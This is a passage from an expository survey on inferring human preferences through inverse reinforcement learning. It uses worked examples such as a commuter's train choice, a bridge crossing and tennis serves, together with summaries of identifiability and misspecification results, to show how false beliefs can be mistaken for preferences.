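She switches at the median number of successes she expects. With ten mornings, a switch at 8 means her belief is between 74 and 84 percent. With 100 mornings, a switch at 80 narrows the range to between 79.4 and 80.4 percent. Each answer still gives at most one bit, but each new goal divides the possible beliefs at a different point, so an experimenter who varies the goal can learn more than the n log m bits available from a single goal.

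The agent in the theorem carries out the attempts itself. It goes to a state, takes an action, sees where it ends up and returns to try again, and its first move commits it to one side of the bet. Suppose that its chance of achieving any goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible, for goals with up to n steps in sequence. If P is the true probability of a transition, the error in the recovered probability is at most

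√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

Even if an agent succeeds only half as often as it could on goals of 101 steps, its choices reveal a transition probability of 0.8 to within 0.08.

Richens and colleagues wanted to show that capable agents must learn how their environment works, so their theorem recovers the real dynamics. They also point out that if the agent is instead nearly optimal by its own model of the world, the same procedure recovers that model, with the same error bound. This is the version that applies to people with false beliefs, and in it δ measures how badly the agent plans given what it believes.

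An agent that is optimal only for goals it can achieve in a single step provably need not reveal any transition probabilities. The commuter's ordinary choice of train does reveal something, because the analyst knows the value of the direct train and can compare the alternative with it. If every outcome is unknown, one-step choices show at most which action the person thinks is more likely to succeed.

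The method also worked for artificial agents that broke its assumptions. In a random environment with 20 states and five actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals, so the error bound guaranteed nothing. As the agents learned to handle longer goals, the average error in the recovered probabilities still fell at about the rate the theorem would have predicted.

### Noisy and partly informed agents

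Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent always makes the same choice and sees everything relevant. Two papers from 2026 relax both assumptions.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, looks at which side of the bet the agent picks more than half the time. This works if δ is below one half. The limit is needed because someone who chooses by coin toss always has at least half the best possible chance of winning, but their choices reveal nothing. Softmax choosers pick the better side more often than not at any positive β, so with enough repetitions their majority choice changes at the right point.

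Cifuentes also shows that simpler bets are enough. The commuter could bet either that the connection will wait r times in a row or that it will not wait the next time. If she believes it waits 80 percent of the time, she gives seven waits in a row a 21 percent chance, so she prefers that bet to the 20 percent chance that it will not wait next time. She gives eight in a row only a 17 percent chance, so she prefers the other bet. If she switches between seven and eight, her belief is between 79.7 and 81.2 percent.

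Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, uses the choice probabilities themselves. If c_r is the probability of betting on "at most r", the estimate is

P̂ = (1/n) [ Σ_r (1 − c_r) − ½ ]

where the sum runs from r = 0 to n, and any result outside the range from 0 to 1 is moved to the nearer end. Nayebi's bound depends on how well the agent does on average, so it allows for complete failure at a few goals. But part of the error comes from the agent's mistakes, and longer goals don't remove it. For the ten-morning bet, with a prize worth 1 and a belief of 80 percent, a perfect chooser gives an estimate of 75 percent. A softmax chooser gives 73 percent at β = 3 but only 62 percent at β = 1. With 100 mornings, the estimate at β = 1 would still be only about 64 percent, because she sometimes bets on the wrong side even when the answer is obvious.

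Cifuentes proves that the transition probabilities are still recoverable when an agent can't see everything, while Nayebi says that good performance no longer guarantees this. The two papers seem to disagree because Cifuentes states the goals in terms of the true state, even if the agent can't see it. The agent can then achieve a goal without knowing it, and can do as well as possible by moving at random after its first choice, so it needs to know only which side of the bet is more likely. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, and everything looked the same, the agent wouldn't need to know the probabilities at all.

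Nayebi's goals concern observations, so different hidden dynamics can lead to the same behaviour. Nayebi therefore proves a weaker result, that a good agent must remember enough to distinguish between pasts that call for clearly different predictions. This kind of result is more realistic for a commuter who never finds out why her connection was late.

### Assumptions that people don't meet

These theorems mostly assume that the observer sees the exact policy in every situation. With a real person, the observer sees one choice at a time, and only in the situations that person encounters. Levine (2026) lists the number of sampled choices that Richens and Everitt's method would need as an open problem in *Math for AI Safety*. The commuter example also assumes that her 240 mornings are independent, which they aren't if she takes the same train out of habit.

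The methods based on bets require people to reason well about long sequences. Suppose the commuter believes the connection waits 80 percent of the time but underestimates how often it would wait several times in a row. She might then prefer a bet on three waits in a row to a bet on a single failure, but not prefer a bet on four. An observer who trusts her arithmetic will conclude that she believes the figure is between 68 and 72 percent. The observer would be mistaking an error in her planning for a different belief, just as someone using the Lunar Lander fit could mistake slow reactions for a false belief about the game.

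Richens and colleagues also assume that the dynamics stay the same and that the agent can always return and try again, which is impossible if, for example, a bridge collapses. The subjective version of their theorem also requires the agent's beliefs to stay the same, but someone who takes the fast train for 100 mornings will learn how often the connection waits. The experimenter can prevent this learning by asking her which bet she would choose without making her carry it out, though she may then think less carefully about it.

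Some people's beliefs also depend on what they want. The optimists in Chan and colleagues' simulations expect whatever outcome would benefit them, so each new goal changes the dynamics they believe in. An optimistic commuter may expect the connection to wait when she has an interview to get to, but expect it to fail when she would win money if it did. Combining her answers to different bets would produce a set of beliefs she never held all at once.

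Finally, people may not adopt the goal an experimenter gives them. Bets reduce this problem because the prize is the same whichever side someone picks. If the commuter hates changing trains, she has to put up with the change whichever side she bets on, so her dislike doesn't affect her bet. On an ordinary morning, though, it is one of her reasons for taking the direct train.

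## Which further observations separate beliefs from preferences

### Changing the stakes by a known amount

An observer who doesn't know what someone wants can still change what they stand to gain. The man at the bridge crosses on 73 percent of his walks, so his log-odds of crossing are 1. The road is worth 4 to him. If q is the chance he gives himself of getting across and R is the value he places on the prize, then

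β (qR − 4) = 1

One equation can't determine three unknowns. Suppose the observer puts a toll on the road, which lowers its value from 4 to 3. The man now crosses the bridge on 88 percent of his walks, so his log-odds of crossing have risen from 1 to 2. The bridge's value hasn't changed, so the toll widened the gap between the bridge and the road by 1. Since the log-odds also rose by 1, β must be 1, and the bridge must be worth 5, which is 2 more than the road.

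The observer then removes the toll and promises the man a bonus of 2 if he gets across. His log-odds again rise from 1 to 2. He collects the bonus only if the bridge holds, so the rise equals β × q × 2, which makes q 0.5 and the prize worth 10. A man who gave himself a 0.25 chance and valued the prize at 20 would have reacted the same way to the toll, but the bonus would have raised his log-odds only to 1.5.

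The bonus has to depend on the outcome, because a payment of 2 just for stepping onto the bridge would raise the log-odds by 2 whatever the man thought of his chances.

This method measures the man's belief more reliably than his preference. If the crossing itself has a utility of −3 for him, the bonus still gives a q of 0.5, but the prize is then worth 16. Potential shaping still allows the observer to offset a greater dislike of the crossing with a higher value for the prize.

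The method also assumes that an extra 2 is worth 2 to him. If he already expects a large prize and the bonus adds only 1.6 to its value, the observer will put his belief at 0.4 and the prize at 12.5. The method further assumes that the offer doesn't change what he believes. Unexpectedly offering people money to cross a bridge, for example, may make them think it's dangerous.

Estimating q also takes a lot of data. With 100 walks under the toll and 100 under the bonus, its standard error is about 0.22, almost as large as the difference between 0.5 and 0.25. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes about 1,900 walks under each.

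### What tennis players believe about their serves

In professional sport, the stakes are known without any experiment. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025) assumed that the server wants to win the service game, and set the reward to 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The server can aim to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body. The relevant beliefs are the server's estimates of how likely each serve is to land in, and how likely the server is to win the rally if it does.

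The researchers used records that volunteers had compiled from match videos, focusing on ten pairings of former world number ones on hard courts, such as Nadal serving to Djokovic. Each pairing had about 1,000 to 2,400 serves. They first estimated the real chances from the outcomes of the serves, then looked for the beliefs under which a softmax chooser would have served as the player did.

If players knew the real chances and maximised them, every direction they used in a given situation would offer the same chance of winning. Otherwise they could win more often by using the best direction more. Anderson and colleagues rejected that equality for most of the pairings. They calculated that the best choice of directions would raise the server's chance of winning a game by between 6 and 20 percentage points. Nadal's chance against Djokovic would rise from 71 to 92 percent if Djokovic didn't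 adapt.

Because Anderson and colleagues knew the servers' goal, they could compare two explanations for the shortfall. Servers might have false beliefs, or they might plan badly, for instance by thinking only about the current point. A server who knew the real chances but thought only about the current point would do at most about one percentage point worse than one who planned the whole game. Anderson and colleagues therefore attribute the shortfall mainly to false beliefs.

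The estimates of players' beliefs are less certain than that conclusion suggests. The analysts fitted the same 32 numbers to both where players served and what happened to the serves. Fitting the outcomes pulls the estimates towards the truth, so the players' actual beliefs may be further from it. The estimates also depend on how far ahead the analysts assume a player looks. By a standard measure that penalises extra parameters, the best model had the player looking ahead to the end of the point for four pairings, only to the current serve for three, and to the end of the game for one. For the other two pairings, a purely descriptive model scored better than all three. When the analysts assumed that Agassi was planning the whole game against Sampras, the fitted beliefs implied that he would win 72 percent of his service games, but he actually won 87 percent.

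There is also some doubt about whether the chances of winning a point are unequal. Earlier studies, including one with nearly 500,000 serves, found them equal. Anderson and colleagues think those studies missed the differences by pooling serves that followed different previous serves. They rejected equal chances for nine of the ten pairings when they allowed for previous serves, but for only two when they didn't. The outcomes gave little sign that previous serves mattered, and they suggest that receivers may cancel the effect by adjusting their position.

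A server might also choose a slightly worse serve direction now to keep the receiver guessing later. The model takes the receiver's behaviour as fixed, so it would attribute that choice to a false belief. So even when the goal is known, an analyst needs the right account of how people pursue it. Rawat and Rust cite the study as a case where a known reward makes beliefs identifiable, but note that it also relies on restricting the form those beliefs can take.

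### How many known tasks are enough

Without such restrictions, one task is rarely enough. The man who moves between three rooms by pressing one of two buttons has 12 free numbers in his believed dynamics. Suppose an observer knows his β and discount factor and can set his rewards. Each task then provides three log-odds, one for each room, so the observer needs at least four tasks to get 12 equations. In general, with |S| states and |A| actions, the minimum is |A|(|S| − 1)/(|A| − 1), or 132 tasks for 100 states and four actions. If β is also unknown, the observer needs a fifth task in the three-room example.

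Four tasks may still not be enough. If they differ only by a constant added to every reward, they all produce the same behaviour. Even very different tasks can be insufficient. Suppose each button does the same thing in every room, and consider two men with these beliefs about where they will end up.

| | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First man, left button | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| First man, right button | 30% | 30% | 40% |
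| Second man, left button | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Second man, right button | 20% | 40% | 40% |

Both men think that pressing left instead of right makes room 1 more likely by 20 percentage points and room 3 less likely by the same amount. If the observer pays them only for being in particular rooms or pressing particular buttons, they will behave identically on every task.

The general reason takes a little algebra. Write P_L and P_R for the believed dynamics of the two buttons, as matrices with a row for each room. On any task, let r be the known rewards for pressing right, and let h be the amount by which the value of each room exceeds the Q-value of pressing right there. With soft Q-values, h is −(1/β) log π(right | s), which the observer can calculate from how often the man presses right. The Bellman equation gives

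V = (I − γP_R)⁻¹ (r + h)

The gap between the buttons' Q-values, less the known gap in their immediate rewards, is γ(P_L − P_R)V. The man's beliefs therefore affect his choices only through the matrix

M = γ (P_L − P_R)(I − γP_R)⁻¹

Each row of M sums to zero, so M has only six free numbers. Tasks of this type can reveal those six but never all 12. The same holds for ordinary Q-values, with a different formula for h.

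Six numbers are missing, which is how many it takes to describe one button. If the observer already knows what the man believes about the right button, two well-chosen tasks are enough to work out what he believes about the left one. In the bridge example, the road corresponds to the right button, because everyone agrees on where it leads.

Alternatively, the observer can offer a bonus when a particular action has a particular result. A bonus of 2 for reaching room 1 by pressing left is worth 1 to the first man and 0.8 to the second, so it tells them apart. The bets on how often a connection waits also avoid the problem, because their payoff depends on a whole series of outcomes. The Lunar Lander study had nine known tasks, but it also restricted players' beliefs to seven physical quantities.

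### An action whose reward is known

Economists often take the opposite approach, assuming people's beliefs in order to infer their rewards. The anchor action then gives one known reward per state. Rawat and Rust explain that this is exactly enough to determine the others, because it leaves |S|(|A| − 1) unknown rewards and there are the same number of free choice probabilities.

A wrong anchor can make a prediction wrong, as the bridge example shows. Suppose the man's reward for crossing is −3 and the prize is worth 16 to him, but the analyst sets the reward for crossing to 0 and so infers that the prize is worth 10. Engineers then replace the bridge with one that never fails, and the council improves the road until it is worth 11 to him. The analyst calculates that taking the new bridge is worth 10 to the man and predicts that he will cross it on 27 percent of his walks. It is actually worth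 13 to him, so he crosses on 88 percent.

The mistake shows up as soon as the dynamics change, so an analyst who can watch him before and after the repair doesn't need the anchor. Half the prize minus the dislike is 5 before the repair, and the whole prize minus the dislike is 13 after it. Only a prize of 16 and a dislike of 3 satisfy both equations.

### Watching the same person in two environments

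Cao and colleagues turn this into a theorem. An environment here means a set of dynamics and a discount factor. The theorem concerns someone who chooses by soft Q-values with a known β and has the same reward function in both environments. Each environment alone leaves one free number per state, the state's value. The reward function must be the same whichever environment the analyst calculates it from, so

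(1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) = (1/β) log π̃(a|s) + ṽ(s) − γ̃ Σ_s′ P̃(s′|s,a) ṽ(s′)

where the tildes mark the second environment. There is one equation for each action in each state, and two unknown values for each state.

Behaviour can determine a reward function only up to a constant, because adding the same constant to every reward leaves the policy unchanged. Cao and colleagues call two environments "value-distinguishing" if, roughly, any other change to the reward function would alter the policy in at least one of them. They prove that in such a pair, either the two policies determine the reward function up to a constant, or no reward function fits them both.

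If no values fit the person's choices, the analyst learns that an assumption is wrong. The problem with three rooms and two buttons gives six equations for six unknown values, but one of those values is just the constant, so one equation is left over as a check. If the check fails, the person's rewards may have changed, β may be wrong, or the person may not believe what the analyst thinks they believe. This check isn't available when the analyst has only a single environment and puts no restrictions on the reward function.

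The two environments should also differ substantially. If the repair raised the chance of crossing from 0.5 to only 0.55, the analyst would have to divide the change in the bridge's value by 0.05, so an error of 0.1 in that change would become an error of 2 in the estimate of the prize. Cao and colleagues likewise note that their equations are reliable in practice only if small errors in the estimated policies don't grow too much in the solution.

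Choices made under different discount factors can separate beliefs from preferences as well as choices made under different dynamics. To observe them, the analyst would probably need two people, one more patient than the other, and would have to assume that they want the same things.

### Choosing the environments

An experimenter who can design the environments can make them differ as much as needed. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows how to find a person's rewards for states with very few experiments, if the person always takes the best action and the experimenter can impose any dynamics.

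The method starts by pairing off the states and letting the person choose which state in each pair to stay in. One experiment can run all these comparisons and halve the number of candidates for the best state. Repeating this finds the best state, and a similar procedure finds the worst. In each remaining state, the experimenter then lets the person either stay there or take a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best one otherwise. If the person is indifferent when α is 0.3, the state's reward is 70 percent of the way from the lowest reward to the highest. The experimenter can search for the switching point in every state at the same time, halving the range with each experiment. For 100 states, about 21 experiments are enough to place every reward within 1 percent of the full range.

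Real experimenters have fewer options. They might be able to move the walls of a maze, but not send a mouse instantly from one corner to another. For this case, the paper proposes choosing at each step the environment guaranteed to rule out the most remaining reward functions. It proves that this method needs only slightly more experiments than the best possible plan. In its simulations on a 10 × 10 grid, one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single environment, even the best of many versions of the standard method had a largest error on any square that averaged more than 5.

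Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea to softmax choosers with a known β. Their method first uses each available environment in turn to roughly estimate the rewards. It then picks the environment where the person's behaviour would be most sensitive to whatever is still uncertain. They prove that after the first phase, the loss from acting on the estimated rewards falls roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many environments are available.

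They tested it with simulated people in 100 random mazes, each with three goals of different value. A version that skipped the first phase did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. The full method caught up with that version after about 60 demonstrations, which suggests that its first phase was longer than necessary. In another test, they used ten environments that differed from one another to varying degrees, and tried out the inferred rewards in new environments. The method's worst shortfall was about a third smaller than with taking turns, and about half as large as with a single environment. When all ten environments revealed the same things about the rewards, choosing among them made no difference.

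Surprisingly, the method often picked mazes where walls block every goal. A simulated person who knows the goals are blocked wanders at random, which shows that they value all the squares within reach equally.

### Beliefs have to follow the environment

A real person who didn't know the goals were out of reach would behave quite differently in such a maze. They would probably search near the goals for a way in. An analyst who assumed the person knew the layout would conclude that the person liked the squares beside the walls.

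All of these results identify rewards only if the person's beliefs follow each change of environment, because the theorems use the real dynamics and assume that people act on them. Suppose the man at the bridge values the prize at 10, doesn't mind crossing and originally gives himself a 0.5 chance of crossing safely. Engineers make the bridge perfectly safe, but he only half trusts them and raises his estimate to 0.75. The bridge is now worth 7.5 to him, up from 5. An analyst who assumes that he knows it is safe will attribute this rise of 2.5 to an increase of 0.5 in his chances, and will conclude that the prize is worth only 5 to him and the crossing itself 2.5. If he hasn't heard about the repair, his behaviour won't change, and the analyst will conclude that the prize is worth nothing to him and the crossing itself 5.

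His beliefs needn't be accurate, provided that the analyst knows what they are in each environment. The bonus can measure them. After the repair, a bonus of 2 raises his log-odds by 1.5, which gives a belief of 0.75. The analyst then divides the rise of 2.5 in the bridge's value by the real change of 0.25 in his belief, and correctly gets 10. (The experimenter would have to improve the road first, because otherwise he would cross almost every time with or without the bonus.)

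Villin and colleagues prove guarantees that allow for people who fall short of the best policy, but add an error proportional to the shortfall. The guarantees are still useful when a person slightly misunderstands a new environment, but much less so when the misunderstanding is large, which is more likely when the environment is unfamiliar. The environments that would be most informative about a well-informed person may therefore be among the riskiest to use with anyone else.

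### Watching people learn

People's beliefs also change as they learn, without an experimenter's help. In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020), Harry Giles and Lawrence Chan found that, in some small simulated examples, an observer could infer more about preferences from someone who was still learning than from a noisily rational person whose behaviour stayed the same. They also found that the inferences could be badly wrong if the observer had the wrong model of the learner.

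In the bridge example, learning can help separate beliefs from preferences. Suppose the man holds his belief as firmly as if he had already seen four people try to cross. If he thinks the chance of crossing safely is 0.5, that is like having seen two succeed. When he watches another person cross safely, his estimate rises to three out of five, or 0.6. With a prize of 10, crossing is now worth 6 to him. For a man who started at 0.25 with a prize of 20, the same event raises the estimate from one in four to two in five, so crossing is now worth 8. The two men behaved identically before the event, but their log-odds of crossing are now 2 and 4.

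The observer also has to work out how firmly each man holds his belief. If the second man's belief carried as much weight as 14 earlier attempts instead of four, a safe crossing would raise his estimate only to 0.3, and the bridge would be worth 6 to him, as it is to the first man. If both men then saw someone fall through, the first man's estimate would return to 0.5 and he would cross on 73 percent of his walks. The second man's estimate would fall only to 0.28, and he would cross on 84 percent.

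This assumes that the observer knows both what the man saw and how he learns. The student's walk to the food trucks was so informative because the observer knew what the student had seen. If the first man gives bad news only half the weight of good news, an observer who expects him to weigh both equally will wrongly conclude that the prize is worth 15 to him and that he originally put his chance at one in three.

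### Asking people what they expect

It may be simpler to ask the man how likely he thinks he is to get across. If he says 50 percent and means it, the observer can divide 5 by 0.5 and needs no bonuses or repairs. In *Measuring Expectations* (2004), the economist Charles Manski argued that economists should measure expectations instead of assuming them, because many combinations of preferences and expectations can explain the same choices. Economists had long distrusted what people say about themselves and preferred to infer everything from choices. By 2004, however, surveys had shown that most people are willing to answer in percentages and that their answers are informative, although people tend to round them, often to 50.

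Experimenters can also pay people to answer carefully. Under one common rule, someone who reports a probability x for an event loses an amount proportional to (1 − x)² if the event happens and x² if it doesn't. A person who cares only about the average payment does best by reporting what they believe, but someone who dislikes risk does better by moving their answer towards 50 percent. A paid answer is therefore another choice with known stakes, and inferring a belief from it requires the same assumption about how people value money.

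It is harder to establish whether people act on the beliefs they report. Yaw Nyarko and Andrew Schotter tested this in *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs* (2002). Pairs of people repeatedly played a game with two options each, and before each round they reported how likely they thought their opponent was to choose each option. They chose the option that was better according to their own report about three quarters of the time, compared with the half expected from guessing. The reports also explained their choices better than beliefs the researchers calculated from the opponent's past moves.

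Miguel Costa-Gomes and Georg Weizsäcker got a less encouraging result in *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games* (2008). Their participants played 14 games with three options each, and separately reported what they expected their opponents to do. In almost half of the games, their choice wasn't the best one given their own report. Some of this could be softmax noise, particularly where two options were almost equally good. But the mismatch also followed a pattern. People seemed to think harder about their opponent's incentives when reporting a belief than when choosing a move. If so, asking people for their beliefs produced better beliefs than the ones they acted on.

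Asking people is probably most reliable for beliefs they have already thought about and can put into words, such as how often a connecting train waits. It is much less promising for skills. A Lunar Lander player may fire the engine at a consistent height but have no idea how to put a number on its strength.

When a person has stated a belief, an observer can check it against a choice. Suppose the man at the bridge says he has a 50 percent chance of getting across, and his β is 1. A bonus of 2 for getting across should then raise his log-odds of trying by 1. If it raises them by only 0.5, he is choosing as though his chance were 25 percent, and the observer should use that figure to work out what the prize is worth to him.

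## What goes wrong when the assumed beliefs are wrong

Often no such check is possible, and the analyst has to guess what the man believes about the bridge. If they only want to predict his next hundred walks over the same bridge, a wrong guess may do no harm, because the inferred reward compensates for the error. But the wrong guess causes problems when they use that reward to advise him or to predict what he will do somewhere else.

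### A perfect fit that gives bad advice

The misinformed commuter thinks the connection waits on 20 percent of mornings, when it actually waits on 80 percent. An analyst who assumes she knows the real figure will conclude either that an early arrival is worth 1.25 to her instead of 5, or that changing trains lowers her utility by 1.5. Both explanations fit her choices perfectly.

Suppose the railway offers a guaranteed connection, or opens a new express that always arrives early and requires no change of trains. The table shows what each option would be worth to her, given how the trains really run. The direct train is worth 1 in every column.

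| Option | Her real rewards | Early arrival worth 1.25 | Dislike of changing trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast train as it runs now | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fast train with a guaranteed connection | 2.5 | 0.63 | 1 |
| New express | 2.5 | 0.63 | 2.5 |

An adviser who accepts the first explanation will tell her to ignore the express and stay on the direct train, which leaves her 1.5 worse off every morning. They will also predict that she takes the express 25 percent of the time, when at β = 3 she would take it 99 percent of the time. An adviser who accepts the second explanation will give the right advice about the express but will see no advantage in a guaranteed connection. Both explanations already lead to bad advice about today's trains, but nobody would notice, because the advice matches what she does.

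In a blog post on misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning, Steinhardt and Evans give several examples of how wrong assumptions about what a person knows can lead to wrong conclusions about what they want. If someone walks to a cafe that has already closed, an analyst who assumes they knew it was closed may conclude that they wanted a walk. If someone keeps forgetting their passwords, an analyst who assumes they remember them may conclude that they enjoy resetting them.

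The model that best predicts a person's behaviour can still be wrong about their goals. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which they enjoy boring tasks is right on 99 of the 100 days. A model with the right goal but a few wrong details might be wrong on two days, and would therefore be rejected in favour of the first. If a short-cut to the goal then opens up, the first model predicts that the person will ignore it and carry on with the boring task.

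Steinhardt and Evans also simulated a woman who has nine days to finish a tedious piece of work and leaves it until the last day. They fitted a model in which she plans well apart from softmax noise. After six days of waiting, the model assigned a very high probability to finishing being worth less to her than the effort. When she finally did the work, the estimate returned almost to its starting value, because heavy noise was now the best explanation for the whole record. A model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

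A hard case is a smoker who would go on smoking even if an effective treatment existed, perhaps because he expects to relapse whatever he does. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour in a wide range of situations, so even watching him in new environments might not show that the theory is wrong.

### Which errors an analyst can afford

These examples show that a wrong assumption can do harm, but not which assumptions matter most. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answer this for an analyst with unlimited data. Their weaker standard requires the inferred reward to have the same best policies as the true one. Assuming softmax over ordinary Q-values meets this standard for anyone who takes every action occasionally and the best action most often, however their other mistakes are distributed. This supports treating errors as noise.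 The result doesn't cover the misinformed commuter, because she usually takes the train that is actually worse for her.

The stricter standard requires the inferred reward to rank all policies correctly, including bad ones. Under the softmax model, a wrong β is the only error that leaves this ranking intact. An analyst who assumes a β of 1 for someone whose β is 3 can still fit the behaviour by tripling every reward, which doesn't change the ranking. Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β does serious harm, but their data were limited and their candidate rewards all had the same overall size, so rescaling the rewards couldn't compensate for the error.

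A ranking is either right or wrong, so this analysis can't distinguish a small error from a large one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore measure the distance between two reward functions. They first remove whatever can't affect the ranking of policies. One such change is potential shaping. Another is moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. From all the equivalent versions of each reward function, they take the smallest and scale it to length 1. The distance is half the length of the straight line between the results:

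d(R₁, R₂) = ½ ‖s(R₁) − s(R₂)‖

Here s(R) is the standardised version of R. A distance of 0 means that the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, and a distance of 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. The distance also limits how much someone could lose by optimising the wrong reward. For the commuter's choice between the two existing trains, her real rewards favour the fast train and the inferred ones favour the direct train, so the distance is 1. (Skalse and Abate describe a distance of 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, but by their formula it is an angle of 60 degrees, and a right angle gives 0.71.)

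### Why a tiny error about the dynamics can matter

Skalse and Abate prove that if the assumed dynamics differ at all from the ones the person acts on, no guarantee tighter than 0.5 is possible. The theorem applies to any model in which behaviour depends only on an action's average reward, which includes optimal choice and both kinds of softmax. It also requires that any reward function could be the true one.

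Suppose a commuter thinks her connection waits on 79 percent of mornings, when it actually waits on 80. She values early arrival at 5 and late arrival at 0. Another commuter has the same belief but strongly prefers to arrive late, valuing early arrival at −79 and late arrival at 316. Both expect an average reward of 3.95 from the fast train, so they behave identically.

At the real figure of 80 percent, the fast train's average reward is 4 for the first commuter and 0 for the second. After discounting, it is worth 2 to the first and 0 to the second, while the direct train is worth 1 to both. Their real interests are therefore opposite, so their reward functions are a distance of 1 apart. An analyst who sees the same behaviour from both must infer the same reward function for both, and that function will be at least 0.5 away from at least one of the real ones.

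The theorem about the discount factor similarly shows that even a slightly wrong value allows an arbitrarily large error. It covers any model that potential shaping leaves unchanged, provided that the person's actions affect what happens next in at least one state. Suppose taking a detour brings an extra reward of 95 now and an extra cost of 100 one step later. If the person's γ is 0.95, these cancel and don't affect their choices. An analyst who assumes a γ of 0.9 would value the same combination at 5. If both amounts were a thousand times larger, they would still cancel for the person, but the analyst's error would be 5,000.

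People may not discount by a constant factor. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of someone who divides a reward t steps away by 1 + t. Buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefits one step after that have a reward of 30. Beforehand, the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so the person buys the membership. Once they have it, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so they go home. An analyst who assumes a constant discount factor might conclude that this person enjoys buying memberships. Skalse and Abate prove that, in general, even an analyst who knows how such a person discounts can't infer enough about the reward to find the best policy.

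The theorems about dynamics and discounting are worst-case results, so a single pair of reward functions is enough to prove them. That pair can be unrealistic, since nobody really values being late at 316. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that the results may fail if the analyst can rule such rewards out. For example, if only one transition carries any reward, a wrong discount factor does no harm because it doesn't affect which policies are best. But the analyst has to be right about which rewards to rule out.

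For the commuter, fixing the rewards for arriving on time and late at 2 and 0 is enough to infer the reward for arriving early. The inferred reward is 5 times the probability she assigns to the connection waiting, divided by the real probability. With only one unknown reward, a small error about her belief has a small effect: if she believes 79 percent, the inferred reward is 4.94, close to the true value of 5. If she believes 20 percent, it is 1.25. The analyst gives the right advice about the new express as long as the inferred reward is above 2, which requires her to believe that the connection waits on more than 32 percent of mornings.

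### When small errors stay small

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask whether this holds more generally. They measure error in the human model as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real policy and the assumed one, and error in the reward as the squared distance between its true and inferred parameters.

Their first result concerns tasks with a continuous range of actions. For any assumed model and any set of observations, they can construct a hypothetical person who matches the model as closely as they like, in every state and for every possible reward, but whose inferred reward has a squared error more than half the largest possible.

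In an example from Hong and colleagues, someone picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ determines whether they prefer low or high numbers. This person's θ is close to 0, but they irrationally overvalue a tiny range of numbers around 1. The range is so narrow that their policy is almost the same as the softmax model's. The analyst sees one choice, the number 1, and wrongly infers that θ is close to 1. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely, because the bias has to fall exactly on the actions the analyst happened to see.

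Their second result is more encouraging. Under certain conditions, the average squared error satisfies

E ‖θ_inferred − θ_true‖² ≤ (2/c) × D

where D is the average divergence between the real and assumed policies over the states the person visits. One condition is that the data have a unique best-fitting reward. The other is that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downwards everywhere by at least an amount c. Roughly, if raising a parameter has made an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues found a simple violation on a 3 × 3 grid, where going up is the best action when a reward is below 4 or above 6 but not in between.

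This result is compatible with the theorems of Skalse and Abate. Potential shaping changes the reward without changing any probability, so there is no curvature in that direction and the condition fails. The guarantee therefore covers only problems where the analyst has already removed the freedom to shape the reward in this way. The bound also depends on the constant c. It is weak for softmax choosers who almost never make mistakes, because they produce very little curvature, even though they seem the easiest people to model.

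Hong and colleagues also prove that D grows at most in proportion to the error in the person's believed dynamics:

D ≤ 2 |A| R_max Δ / (1 − γ)²

Here |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest reward, and Δ is the largest total difference between real and believed probabilities for any action. With five actions, a largest reward of 3 and a γ of 0.98, as in the paper's grid experiments, the multiplier is 75,000. An error of 0.01 in the believed dynamics then gives a limit of 750. For comparison, someone who always takes the same one of five actions has a divergence of only 1.6 from a model that picks at random. The bound shows that the error shrinks as beliefs become more accurate, but it is far too loose to estimate the size of the error in practice.

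In experiments on three small grids, a simulated person could head for a distant goal worth 3 or settle for a nearer stop worth 1, with lava along the way. Moves went in the wrong direction 30 percent of the time. Some simulated people underestimated this risk, and others discounted the future too heavily. In both cases, small differences in policy led to small errors in the inferred value of the goal. The same was true in a version of Lunar Lander where the simulated pilots misjudged the power of their engines, and in another where they were still learning to fly.

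Hong and colleagues then recorded ten real people playing the game. Many didn't allow properly for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players' combined behaviour, and used mixtures of this program and a near-optimal pilot as the assumed model. The error in the inferred position of the landing pad fell as the imitation program's share of the mixture rose.

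These results are reassuring, but the tests were fairly easy. Each had just one unknown reward parameter, so there were few ways to mistake a false belief for a preference. The models of the human players also improved by moving directly towards the correct ones, which an analyst can't arrange without already knowing how people behave. Skalse and Abate also criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring error by squared distance. Doubling every reward can produce a large distance without changing what someone wants, and two very small rewards with opposite signs are close together even though they lead to opposite policies.

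The error may also be large. In one of Chan and colleagues' grids, a person who planned at most four steps ahead went to a nearby reward because a better one was too far away for them to consider. A softmax observer concluded that the two rewards were about equally good.

### What an analyst can still conclude

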